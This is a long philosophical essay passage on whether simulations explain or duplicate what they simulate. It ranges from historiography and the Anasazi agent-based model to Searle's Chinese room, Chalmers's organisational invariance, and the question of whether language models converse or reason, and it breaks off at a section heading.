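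Danto also asked whether the Chronicle could describe actions, which are much of what historians write about. "She rang the bell" seems to be a narrative sentence, because it is true only if something she did made the bell sound a moment later. Danto replied that the Chronicler can use sentences such as "she is writing a book", which may be true even if she never finishes it. Haddock doubts that this works, because the Chronicle lists particular events and an unfinished action may not yet be a particular event, but he concedes that the argument isn't conclusive. In any case, "she is writing a book" describes the movements of a pen in terms of what the writer is trying to do, which a film of the pen might not show.

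### Winks, twitches and emperors

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known example of this difficulty. Two boys rapidly close their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is winking to an accomplice. A third boy closes his eye in the same way to make fun of the wink. Ryle contrasted a thin description, which covers only the movement of the eyelids, with a thick description, which includes what each boy was doing. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz took up the term "thick description" in a 1973 essay. He argued that anthropologists have to work out what people's behaviour means to them, including the shared codes that make a closed eye a signal.

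The example shows what a film of the boys' faces would miss. Like Socrates' complaint about bones and sinews, the example is less effective against an account that also covers brains. Danto's Chronicler could also write down that one boy meant to signal. But a reader of the brain states would need the kind of dictionary Fodor discussed, with entries for intentions, and would also have to know the code, which depends on what people in that community have learned to do.

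Even knowing what someone intended doesn't give us every description of what they did. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus fetches weapons from the armoury in a hurry and leaves the door ajar, which lets his mother's suitors arm themselves. Van den Akker, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, says a deed is an action only if it is intentional under one of its descriptions. Telemachus meant to arm himself and his father. "He let the suitors arm themselves" describes the same deed by its consequences, and a record of his mind at the time would not include that description.

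R. G. Collingwood, a British philosopher and archaeologist, thought that historians recover people's reasons by re-enacting their thoughts. In *The Idea of History* (1946), he considers a historian reading an emperor's edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman laws. Besides translating the words, the historian has to see the problem as the emperor saw it, consider the possible ways of dealing with it, and go through the emperor's reasons for choosing the one he did.

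Re-enactment is a kind of simulation that reproduces the emperor's reasons but not sensations such as his headaches. Collingwood made the stronger claim that someone who follows one of Euclid's arguments today thinks the same thought as Euclid, which would make the re-enactment more like a duplicate. He didn't extend this claim to sensations and feelings.

If Collingwood is right, a simulation can sometimes capture the meaning of what it reproduces. The historian's run differs from the café table because the historian understands the emperor's reasons and could suggest what he would have done about a different problem. The historian can still be wrong about those reasons, since several lines of thought may lead to the same edict, and other evidence is needed to tell which one the emperor followed.

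### A papal election in the classroom

Ada Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, uses a large re-enactment to prepare students to read Machiavelli, who assumed that his readers knew the politics of his day. Over three weeks, sixty students play cardinals, monarchs and officials in the papal election of 1492. Each student receives more than twenty pages about their character's goals, allies, enemies and resources, such as armies and marriageable nieces. The students write letters, trade favours and elect a pope, and then war usually breaks out. Palmer has moved some characters in time so that students who know the real outcome can't reproduce it.

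One year, Palmer's class met with a course on Machiavelli's political thought, and both groups discussed what Machiavelli would say if Milan suddenly became a republic. The political science students said the republic would be very unstable, because its people had no republican tradition and ambitious families would try to take over. Palmer's students all turned to look at the student who was playing the king of France before any of them spoke. Then they said it would depend on whether a certain cardinal was close to the pope, how badly two Roman families were feuding, and whether the Holy Roman Emperor was free to defend the city.

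The students could have learned the names and alliances from a record. But a record of events contains only the choices people made, while the students also had to weigh choices they then rejected, without knowing how things would end. The philosopher Louis Mink said that people tell stories but do not live them, since a battle is decisive or a plan a failure only in retrospect. Danto's Chronicler lacks this hindsight, but a modern reader has it and can easily forget that the cardinals didn't.

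Repeating the simulated election adds information that no single record contains. The same powerful cardinals are always the leading candidates, but the alliances in the war that follows differ each time. Comparing the runs suggests which outcomes depended on individual decisions, but only as far as Palmer's character sheets match the real situation. The students also bring modern attitudes and knowledge of later history. Some researchers try to keep these out of simulated people by training language models only on old texts. The evidence for what the students learn comes from Palmer's experience of teaching them, and would be stronger if a comparison class had studied the same events from a record.

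### Laws and empathy

The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that putting oneself in another person's place was useful but explained nothing by itself. In a 1942 paper, he argued that historians explain an event the way physicists do, by showing that it follows from earlier conditions and general laws. One of his examples was the farmers who left the Dust Bowl for California. In his view, drought and sandstorms explain their move because people tend to move to places with better living conditions. Historians usually leave such laws unstated, and Hempel said that most historians offer only "explanation sketches," which further research has to fill in.

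In Hempel's view, imagining oneself as one of the farmers may suggest the right law, but it isn't necessary and doesn't show that the explanation is correct. A historian who can't imagine being a paranoid ruler may still be able to explain the ruler's behaviour using what psychologists know about paranoia.

Mink objected that laws of this kind don't cover the events historians want to explain. With such a law, we may be able to predict that a famine will cause migration, but not how many people will leave, when they will go or where. Northcott agrees that history has few usable laws, but notes that this is true whether or not Danto is right. He also mentions the philosopher James Woodward's theory that, roughly, something is a cause if intervening to change it would change the effect. On this theory, the events in Prague can count as a cause of the war without any law linking such events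 to wars.

If Woodward is right, Hempel asked for too much when he demanded laws. Hempel's warning about empathy still holds, because feeling that one understands the emperor is no evidence of what the emperor would have done in other circumstances. Palmer's students made similar counterfactual claims about Milan, and a historian would need evidence from outside the classroom to check them.

### Growing the history of a valley

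A computer model of a farming society in Arizona's Long House Valley shows how difficult such checks are, even with good data. Ancestral Puebloans, often called the Anasazi, grew maize in the 96-square-kilometre valley until about 1300. Researchers have used tree rings, pollen and sediments to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced in each year from 400 to 1400. Surveys of ruins show roughly how many households there were and where they lived.

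*Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) filled this landscape with agents, units in a program that each follow rules of behaviour. Each agent is a household of five people, each of whom eats 160 kilograms of maize a year. The household can store up to two years' supply. If its stores and expected harvest won't last through the coming year, it looks for the nearest free plot that should feed it, and then for somewhere to live within a kilometre of that plot. If it can't find a plot, it leaves the valley. When a daughter marries, she starts a new household.

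An earlier version of the model had far too many people, and every attempt to reduce their number by changing the agents made the population collapse too soon. For the new version, the researchers let households differ in lifespan, fertility and the chance of splitting, which added six adjustable numbers. They also made the average harvest and its variance adjustable, and then searched for the eight values that brought the model closest to the archaeological estimates. If sₜ is the number of simulated households in year t and hₜ is the archaeologists' estimate, the distance between the two histories is

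(Σ |sₜ − hₜ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the sum of all the yearly gaps, with p = 2 large gaps count for more, and as p goes to infinity only the largest gap counts. With all three, the best fit required harvests of only about 60 per cent of the original setting.

The simulated population follows the estimates closely, although it is too low for the first 200 years and too high at its peak just after 1100. Simulated settlements also cluster along the edges of the valley's zones and shift north over time, as the real ones did. The simulation fails mainly at the end. Diamond (2002), in *Life with the artificial Anasazi*, notes that the real population had completely abandoned the valley by 1300, when the model predicts that the valley could still have supported people.

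Axtell and colleagues conclude from this failure that something other than the harvest must have led the last inhabitants to leave, because in their model the land could have fed a smaller but substantial population between 1270 and 1450. They suggest that people may have left for social reasons, that disease may have struck a badly fed population, or that too few people remained to keep their institutions going.

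A perfect simulation of the valley would have emptied when the real valley did, but it wouldn't have isolated the effect of the harvests until someone altered it and ran it again. The smaller model could isolate that effect because it left so much else out. But the argument depends on the harvest figures, which the researchers had adjusted to fit the population. If the real harvests after 1270 were worse than the model assumes, they may explain more of the departure and leave less to other causes.

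The close fit before 1300 is also weaker evidence about the households than it looks. In *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, Janssen (2009) rebuilt the model and compared it with the valley's carrying capacity, the number of households the land could feed in a given year. Two settings that adjust the carrying capacity account for the fit, and the agents' behaviour adds only a "modest improvement".

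The arithmetic in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* gives the valley's carrying capacity without simulating a single decision. A plot's yield is a base figure for its type of land and the year's weather, multiplied by the plot's quality and by an adjustment for the average harvest. In the north and middle of the valley, the base figure is 821 kilograms in an ordinary year, 1,153 in a very wet one and 617 in a severe drought. A household needs 800 kilograms. With the adjustment at 0.56, Janssen's best value, its plot's quality must be about 1.7 in an ordinary year, 1.2 in a very wet one and 2.3 in a severe drought. The carrying capacity is the number of plots that are good enough. The best adjustment is almost the same with households in the model (0.56) as without them (0.54 or 0.56, depending on the measure of distance).

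The climate record and two fitted numbers therefore account for most of the population curve's shape. Janssen compared the number of households, so the rules may explain more about where people settled.

Epstein has argued that explaining how a social pattern emerges requires growing it in a simulation, and Axtell and colleagues say that their model "goes a long way toward explaining" the valley's history. Grüne-Yanoff, in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, disagrees, and contrasts the model with simulations of car crashes. Engineers can measure the car and calculate the damage from well-confirmed laws of motion. Nobody can observe the Ancestral Puebloans or run experiments on them, and studies of living farming societies show that people's attitudes to sharing and cooperation vary widely. Indefinitely many other rules would produce a similar population curve, so the fit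 gives little reason to believe the model's rules. Grüne-Yanoff considers calling the model a potential explanation, which Hempel defined as one that has everything an explanation needs except, possibly, truth, but so many rules would qualify that the label lends the model little support.

Gunaratne and Garibay (2020) later searched for better rules in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*. Their program combined nine factors that might have influenced a household's choice of farm, such as distance, soil quality and the presence of neighbours, then kept the rules that fitted the population best and recombined them. Good soil, neighbours and a move to another zone turned out to matter more than distance, and models with such rules fitted significantly better than the original. Gunaratne and Garibay say this falsifies the assumption that households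 chose farms by closeness alone. Grüne-Yanoff's objection applies to the new rules too, but they have some independent support, since archaeologists have found signs of political ties between villages in the region.

The Anasazi model runs even though it leaves out religion, politics and disease. A successful run therefore proves less than the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum suggested. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, quote him as writing in 1963 that a simulation "will not operate if you forget anything".

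### Simulated people who give reasons

Axtell and colleagues wrote every rule that their simulated households follow. Many social simulations now use language models instead of hand-written rules. Some of these models are trained to imitate people, such as Centaur, which researchers trained on choices from psychology experiments. Typically, the researcher describes a person and a situation, and the model produces what that person says or does.

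Since nobody wrote the rules, it is hard to tell which part of such a simulation produces the result. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives the example of a simulated social network whose users become polarised. The cause might be the instructions that describe each user, the pattern of connections between them or the algorithm that recommends posts. The paper cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers relied mainly on people or language models to judge whether the behaviour looked realistic.

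As with whole-cell models, the right output doesn't show that the mechanism is right. Zhao and colleagues quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks with logarithmic scales, which give correct answers to multiplications although few people multiply that way. They say researchers who want to explain something must state which parts of the simulation stand for which real causes, then look for evidence that could prove them wrong. Evidence that each simulated user works properly, for example by remembering facts, doesn't show that the simulated network becomes polarised for the same reasons as a real one.

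In *What People Almost Did*, Kim and Boggust (2026) propose judging simulated people by their reasoning as well as their actions. They describe a teenager who drafts a post, worries about who will see it and deletes it, and another who never thinks of posting. Both stay silent, but only the first has a problem that a better-designed platform could solve. One pregnant woman may miss an automated health call because she shares a phone, while another screens it out because she distrusts the caller. Like Ryle's boys, these people behave alike for different reasons, and a health service that wants to reach both women must know why each didn't answer. Totals can hide even more, since a platform's rate of posting may stay the same while different people post for different reasons.

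A simulation meets Kim and Boggust's standard, representational adequacy, if the reasons its agents give match what members of the real group would say in the same situation. To check this, researchers would have to keep each scenario together with the agent's reasoning and action, whereas current tests usually keep only the action. Adequacy also depends on the claim being studied. A simulation might be adequate for studying whether fear of gossip keeps teenagers from posting about their troubles, but useless for studying addiction to the platform.

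Kim and Boggust have not yet measured representational adequacy in any simulation, and they describe how to measure it as an open problem. One difficulty is that a language model's written reasoning may have no effect on what it does next. They suggest editing one reason and checking whether the action changes as it should, which is the same kind of experiment as removing a domino from Hofstadter's input row.

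Even if the action changes, this shows only that the reason matters inside the simulation. Comparing the simulated reasoning with human reasoning requires data from people, who have limited access to their own motives and may prefer to give respectable ones. Kim and Boggust would therefore combine people's reports with other research on the group, and check how the reasons are spread across the group. A simulation could get the number of silent teenagers right, and give realistic reasons for their silence, but attribute the fear to the wrong teenagers.

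## Whether a simulated activity is the activity itself

A simulated teenager may give the same reasons for staying silent as real teenagers do, but that doesn't settle whether anything in the program fears gossip, or even understands what gossip is. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, and much of the debate about simulated minds still consists of replies to him.

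### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a human reader will say no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of such programs said that the programs literally understood the stories.

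Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more characters, and the rules tell him which ones to pass back, identifying each character only by its shape. Although Searle doesn't know it, the people outside are sending him stories and questions, and he is sending back answers. With practice he becomes so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but those are the only stories he understands.

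The target is what Searle calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his reasoning in roughly this form:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle could run any such program without coming to understand Chinese.
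3. So strong AI is false.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, extended the argument from understanding Chinese to thought in general. Thoughts are about things, such as last year's election. Searle took the room to show that a program's rules, which handle symbols by their shape, cannot by themselves make those symbols mean anything, and he concluded that no program is enough for a mind. He applied the same reasoning to neural networks by imagining a gym full of people who speak no Chinese, each doing the job of one unit in the network.

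Searle argued that nothing could think solely because of the program it runs. He still accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, and he allowed that Martians or silicon devices might think too.

### The operator and the whole room

People at Berkeley replied to Searle that he is only one part of a system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters. The whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands it even though no single nerve cell in the speaker's brain does.

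Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the characters and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. If his opponents say some part of him now understands Chinese, he replies that this part has nothing in common with the part that understands English, because it only matches one squiggle with another, whereas he knows that the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers.

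The step from "Searle doesn't understand" to "nothing inside Searle understands" is doubtful. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person could follow to produce moves without knowing the game. A person who memorised the instructions could answer a string of symbols with a good move, but he couldn't say what a knight is or play on a real board. So a person's head can contain a skill that the person, in the ordinary sense, lacks. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), says the operator and the memorised program are two systems in one physical space. He sees no more reason for the operator to share the program's experiences than to share those of an ant inside his skull.

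This shows only that the system might understand when the operator doesn't. Searle objects that his critics' only evidence that it does is its good answers, which he has argued can occur without understanding. A Russian story from 1961, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, raises the same problem. In Anatoly Mickevich's "The Game", 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, each doing small calculations and passing the results to a neighbour. They learn only the next day that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Mickevich's hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking.

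That conviction may rest on an unreliable intuition. A person who worked through a language model with 100 billion weights, at one multiplication a second, would need about 3,000 years to produce each word or piece of a word, and nobody has reliable intuitions about such a process. The philosopher David Cole reversed Searle's exercise by imagining that each of his own nerve cells was conscious. The cells would find it implausible that squirting chemicals at their neighbours amounted to understanding English, and they would be wrong. The operator's failure to understand Chinese is therefore weak evidence about whether the room understands it, though it does count against the view that following the rules must bring understanding to whoever follows them.

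### Water pipes, rainstorms and adding machines

Other critics suggested a program that simulates every firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by replacing the room with a large system of water pipes. Each junction corresponds to a synapse, a connection between two nerve cells, and the man looks up in the rule book which valves to open and shut. After he has turned all the right valves, an answer in Chinese comes out at the far end. Searle thinks it absurd to say that the pipes understand, or that the man and the pipes understand together. In his view, the program copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out what matters, the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

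Searle distinguishes simulation from duplication. Nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave people drenched, and he asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. Ten years later he added that a program can't digest a pizza by simulating digestion or run a car by simulating the burning of petrol. In his view, getting the effects of a stomach or an engine requires duplicating the causes.

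The examples are convincing, but they are all of one kind. Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, points out that a computer that multiplies two numbers is really multiplying them, and that a chess program makes real moves under the rules of the game. Searle himself says that his desk adding machine has calculating capacities, although it understands nothing. The rainstorm example therefore can't support a general rule about everything a computer does. Reichert, in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, accepts it only as a reminder that a simulation doesn't automatically have all the properties of the thing it simulates.

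In 1985 the American philosopher John Haugeland compared imitation and genuine machine intelligence to two kinds of artificial diamond. A simulated diamond, such as a piece of cut glass, is a fake, while a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a factory. Haugeland suggested that "synthetic intelligence" would be a better name for what AI researchers hoped to make. The two kinds of diamond can be told apart because diamond is known to be carbon with its atoms in a particular arrangement. To decide whether a program's understanding is simulated or synthetic, one would need to know what understanding is made of, if it is made of anything.

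### What carries over

Chalmers sorts the cases by whether the property in question is an organisational invariant, meaning that a thing keeps it through every change that preserves the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. Such changes include stretching the thing, moving it, or replacing a part with another that does the same job. An organisational invariant consists in the pattern, so a simulation that reproduces the pattern has the property too. A property doesn't carry over to the simulation if it depends on a particular material or on the thing's effects on the outside world.

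Wetness depends on a material. A towel is wet when it has water in it, and a computer can simulate a soaked towel without containing any water. Digestion also depends on more than the pattern in which parts affect each other. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with pieces of metal that kept the same pattern, at some stage it would no longer break down food or release energy. Chalmers also mentions flying. An aeroplane stops flying when it lands, even if its parts go on affecting each other as before.

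The example of a heart shows why a thing's material and its effects on the outside world should be considered separately. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, notes that a synthetic heart pumps blood and a computational heart doesn't. The synthetic heart contains no muscle, but pumping means moving a liquid, which a plastic device can do. A program can't move liquid unless it is connected to a pump.

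Addition comes out the other way. Suppose a laptop simulates an old mechanical calculator, down to the last gear. The user enters 17 and 25, the simulated gears turn, and 42 appears in the simulated window. The laptop has no gears, but the user can put that 42 in a tax return. What makes the old machine an adding machine is that its output depends on its inputs in a certain way over its whole range, and the laptop reproduces this dependence. (What makes 42 stand for a number is a separate question.)

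The test also requires that the pattern really is in the machine. Searle has claimed that, under a suitable interpretation, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar. If so, which program a machine runs would depend only on how we interpret it. Chalmers answers with a precise version of what Kanai and Ma call implementation. Let f map the machine's physical states and inputs to those of the program, and suppose the program has a rule that takes state S and input I to state S′. Whenever the machine is in a physical state s with f(s) = S and receives an input that f maps to I, it must reliably move to some state s′ with f(s′) = S′. This must hold for every rule in the program, whether or not the rule is ever used.

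Very few objects meet that condition for a sizeable program. A computation with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible states, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and the wall would have to go from each of them to the right next state. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary object does so at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This seems a good answer to the claim about the wall.

### The storm that batters simulated houses

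Defenders of simulated minds sometimes reply to Searle that a simulated hurricane does batter simulated houses. Harnad, who sides with Searle, grants a similar point in saying that a simulated furnace can heat only a simulated house.

The reply is right that it is unfair to dismiss a simulated hurricane because the programmer stays dry, since a real hurricane in Florida doesn't wet a programmer in Oslo either. The simulated hurricane has orderly effects inside the simulation, where more roofs come off if the user raises the wind speed. Since the program runs on a physical machine, some of its memory states really cause changes in others.

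A simulated hurricane can damage simulated houses, but it produces no wind in the computer. Harnad compares a simulation to the equation x² + y² = r², which describes the shape of a circle exactly but isn't round. The simulated houses aren't real houses either, so the damage shows only that the simulation reproduces the relation between hurricanes and houses. The example would be stronger if a simulated householder were frightened when the roof blew off. But the two sides disagree about whether simulated people can be frightened, and the damage to the houses doesn't help settle that.

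Some products of a simulation can be used outside it. Simulated wind can't move anything real, but if a simulated accountant adds up a column of figures, the total is correct for a real business, and a simulated mathematician's proof would be a proof for everyone. This is because sums and proofs don't depend on what they are made from. An explanation of why a simulated roof came off could also be useful to a real builder, but that would leave open whether its author understood it.

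### Promises

An actor who says "I promise to marry you" on stage has promised nothing and can't be held to it, although the words and tone may be the same as in a real proposal. Denis makes this point about chatbots, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a practice in which speakers take on commitments and have to answer for them. A language model can write the sentence that people use to make a promise without being the kind of thing that bears responsibility for keeping it. The company that runs the model may be responsible, as a railway is for a refund guarantee that its ticket machine prints, but in that case the company has made the promise.

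A promise depends on the speaker's standing with other people. It requires no particular material and, unlike pumping, it isn't an effect on the outside world. So the test has to count relations to the outside world as well as effects on it. Chalmers makes the same allowance for knowledge. Someone who knows that a café is open stops knowing it when the café closes, even if nothing in their head changes. For properties like these, the pattern inside a system can supply at most what a brain would. Two simulated people, if they are agents at all, might be able to promise each other something, but neither can bind the person running the program.

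### Conversation and reasoning

Denis argues that a conversation with a language model is a real one, whether or not the model understands anything. On this account, a conversation takes place when contributions address another party, fit the context, respond to what came before, gradually develop a shared topic and can change its direction. For example, a researcher proposes a hypothesis, the model raises an objection, the researcher disputes it and the model reformulates it. A philosophy book may also change a reader's mind, but its text doesn't change in response to the reader's arguments. In another of Denis's examples, the model invents a reference, and the researcher looks it up, complains and receives a corrected answer. The request, the complaint and the revision all took place even though the reference was false.

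When people talk, each contribution usually shapes the next, and both parties have experiences and are responsible for what they say. Denis separates these features and treats only the first as necessary for conversation. By that standard, the people outside the Chinese room are having a conversation too. Searle could accept this without changing his argument, since he never denied that the answers were good.

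Denis's argument is weakest in its definition of conversation. A critic may say that addressing someone means wanting them to understand, and that taking up an objection means seeing its force. If so, Denis's conditions already include understanding, and a model that only appears to meet them isn't conversing. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour either side. A person who discovers that the other party was a program has some reason to feel cheated, but a recipe the two of them worked out still works. Denis has at least shown that a conversation doesn't become fictitious merely because one party differs from the other.

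Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, make a related argument about models that write out their steps before answering. Developers train such a model on worked solutions, then reward it for steps that people or automatic checkers judge sound. When solving a new problem, the model can try an approach, find an error in its own text and start again. Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and say that it can be purely behavioural. They consider understanding useful but not necessary for reasoning, and point out that people often use methods they learned by imitation without grasping the underlying principles.

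In the paper's title, "simulated" means that the model learned to reason by copying people who reason. A process learned by copying needn't be fake. A child who learns long division by imitating the teacher, and then solves new problems correctly, is dividing. Reasoning also looks more like addition than like rain by the test, because it consists of steps that depend on earlier steps.

It is less clear that the reasoning happens in the written steps. Kempt and Lavie cite a theoretical result that language models of the usual design can solve more kinds of problem if they write intermediate steps than if they must answer at once. But they also cite an experiment in which a model did as well with meaningless filler as with written reasoning, and failed with neither. Since the filler had no meaning, any reasoning must have gone on in the network's internal states while it produced the filler.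 This weakens Kempt and Lavie's explanation that models reason by imitating people who think out loud, though it doesn't refute the claim that they reason.

### Consciousness

Chalmers distinguishes psychological properties, such as learning and belief, which consist in a state's causes and effects, from phenomenal properties, which consist in how a state feels to the one who has it. Psychological properties pass the test almost by definition, apart from whatever depends on the environment. He needs a separate argument for phenomenal properties, which he gives in full in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995).

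Chalmers argues that experience depends on a brain's organisation and not on its material. He imagines surgeons replacing someone's nerve cells one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every signal exactly as the cells did. If a silicon brain with the same organisation would have different experiences, there must be two stages on the way, less than a tenth of the brain apart, at which the experiences differ. At the earlier stage, the surgeons install the chips for the later stage beside the cells they are to replace, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch turns a red experience into, for example, a blue one. But the pattern of cause and effect remains the same, so the person says and does nothing new, and can't even think that something odd has happened. Someone could flip the switch back and forth, and the colours would change each time without the person noticing. Chalmers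 finds this absurd, so he rejects the assumption that the silicon brain would have different experiences.

He extends the argument to the Chinese room. Little demons could take over the work of the nerve cells, and then demons could take over their neighbours' work, until a single demon was moving slips of paper in the same pattern. If experience never changed along the way, the whole system would still have it at the end, though the demon wouldn't share it.

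Chalmers and Searle debated this in the New York Review of Books, in *Consciousness and the Philosophers* (1997). Searle says that the argument depends on what "notice" means. If noticing means producing the right behaviour, the person doesn't notice, because the behaviour is the same by stipulation. If it means conscious noticing, Chalmers still has to prove that it stays the same. Harnad objects on similar grounds that the person may well feel the change but, given the premises of the story, cannot act on it.

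The objection is strong. Chalmers has shown that a change in experience without a change in organisation would not affect what the person says or does, so it could not be detected from outside. That is strange, and it may be a good reason to doubt that such changes occur, but it isn't a contradiction. Searle's position also has a gap. He says that a conscious machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's. Chalmers replies that these are just the powers to produce consciousness, which is true but doesn't help anyone identify them. Searle answers that biologists will have to find out how the brain produces consciousness, as they found out how digestion works.

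In *No Dancing in the Chinese Room*, Brice regards Chalmers's argument as a new form of the brain-simulator reply, and thinks Searle has already answered it. The argument and the reply do both start by copying a brain cell by cell. But Searle's answer relies on the reader's feeling that plumbing can't have a mind. Chalmers gives a reason to distrust that feeling, because anyone who keeps it has to say at which stage between brain and plumbing the experience changes.

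Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) use a recent variant of the rainstorm argument in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*. They imagine an AI that begs not to be switched off, and argue that switching it off is permissible. They say a perfect simulation of a mind is not a mind, just as a simulated kidney does not filter blood. This argument has the same weakness as Searle's storm. Filtering is something a kidney does to blood, so the comparison gives no reason to reject the view that consciousness is more like addition.

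Bekkers and Ciaunica rest most of their case on the claim that experience is a basic feature of reality and that its physical sign is autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually makes its own components and so keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. A computer doesn't do this, since it runs on parts that somebody else made. An artificial system that built and maintained itself in this way would meet their criterion, even if it were made of silicon. But the criterion follows from a view of reality that few of their opponents share, and those who reject that view are left with only the kidney example. Bekkers and Ciaunica also separate consciousness from intelligence, and warn of a superintelligent machine that feels nothing, so even if they are right, a machine might still understand a great deal.

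### Understanding

Searle's Chinese room argument was originally about understanding, and he only later described its conclusion in terms of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the original argument doesn't directly support this shift. Someone who rejects Searle's link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program understands Chinese without feeling anything, or that a robot has the consciousness of a dog without understanding any language.

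If understanding is the grasp that people show by explaining things and applying ideas to new cases, it is a psychological property in Chalmers's sense: it consists of what a system can do and the internal connections that let it do so. An accurate simulation of a person who understood the queen sacrifice would have those connections, so by the test it would understand the sacrifice too. The atom-by-atom table from the café would not understand it, because the table only stores results and doesn't work anything out.

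Searle stipulates that the Chinese room gives every answer a Chinese speaker would give, and still denies that it understands Chinese. For him, the brain produces understanding as a gland produces milk, and simulating the chemistry of lactation doesn't produce milk. But we can say what milk is without mentioning how the gland works, and then check whether a given process has made any. Searle describes understanding less clearly. He says that he knows what the English words mean and has no idea what the Chinese ones mean, which is true, but his opponents want to know what that difference consists in.

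Harnad's answer is that it feels like something to understand. A system could then do everything that a person who understands Chinese can do and still lack understanding, because it lacked the feeling. On that view, whether a simulation understands depends partly on whether it is conscious, and the question reaches the same stalemate as the argument over the dancing colours. People do often have such a feeling, but Gelens and colleagues warn that it can be present without the ability to explain. It therefore seems better to treat the feeling as a separate matter and ask whether a simulation has the ability and the connections that produce it.

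The room may also lack any link between the Chinese characters and actual hamburgers. Researchers at Yale proposed to supply one by putting the computer in a robot with a camera and movable arms. Searle replies that he could sit inside the robot and go on matching shapes. Some of the characters would now come from the camera and others would drive the motors, but he wouldn't know that, and he would still understand no Chinese. He is still looking for understanding in the operator, so his reply is open to the same objection as before. Searle also remarks that anyone who thinks the camera matters has conceded that the program alone is not enough. If the camera does matter, understanding is like knowledge in depending partly on things outside the system, and engineers could supply the missing part by connecting a program to the world, without having to duplicate a brain.

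## What gives symbols and processes their meaning

When a laptop simulating an old calculator displays 42, something has to make the pattern on the screen stand for a number. A device's physical details don't always determine what its states stand for, or even what it computes. A standard example is a logic gate, a small circuit that combines signals. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two inputs and one output, each carrying either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high.

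To say what the gate computes, an engineer labels one voltage 1, for "true", and the other 0, for "false". Either choice works, but they give different truth tables:

| Voltages (inputs → output) | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

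The middle column is the table for AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. The right-hand column is the table for OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

An electronic gate might output a high voltage when both of its inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. A bank could use this gate in a vault door with two locks. Turning a key sends a high voltage and a high output opens the door, so the door opens only if both keys turn. A hotel could use an identical gate in a fire alarm with two detectors. Each detector's voltage drops when it senses smoke, and a low output rings the bell, so the bell rings if either detector senses smoke. The bank's gate computes AND, while the hotel's computes OR, but no measurement of the gates themselves would distinguish them.

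Relabelling a device's voltages can't make it compute just any function. A NOT gate turns high voltage into low and low into high, so it computes NOT whichever voltage is labelled 1. The same holds for any circuit built only from gates that compute the same function under both labellings. Engineers also have to measure which voltages a device responds to in the same way. But a gate that computes AND under one labelling computes OR under the other. Both descriptions pass Chalmers's test for running a program because the gate gives the right output for every input under either labelling, whereas the wall behind Searle fails the test. Fresco and colleagues conclude that there may be no fact about which function such a gate computes. They suggest that brains could benefit from this by using one group of nerve cells for several tasks.

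*From Maps to Metabolism* draws the stronger conclusion from the gate that computation has significance only for an observer and so cannot by itself produce consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) replies that the device determines whether a given voltage drives another transistor or stores a memory, whatever anyone calls its voltages. This seems right about the pattern of cause and effect, which exists whether or not anyone observes it. But the pattern doesn't determine whether a high voltage is about a key or about clean air, and the paper leaves open whether a device's surroundings or purpose help determine what it computes.

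### A track in the sand and a man from a swamp

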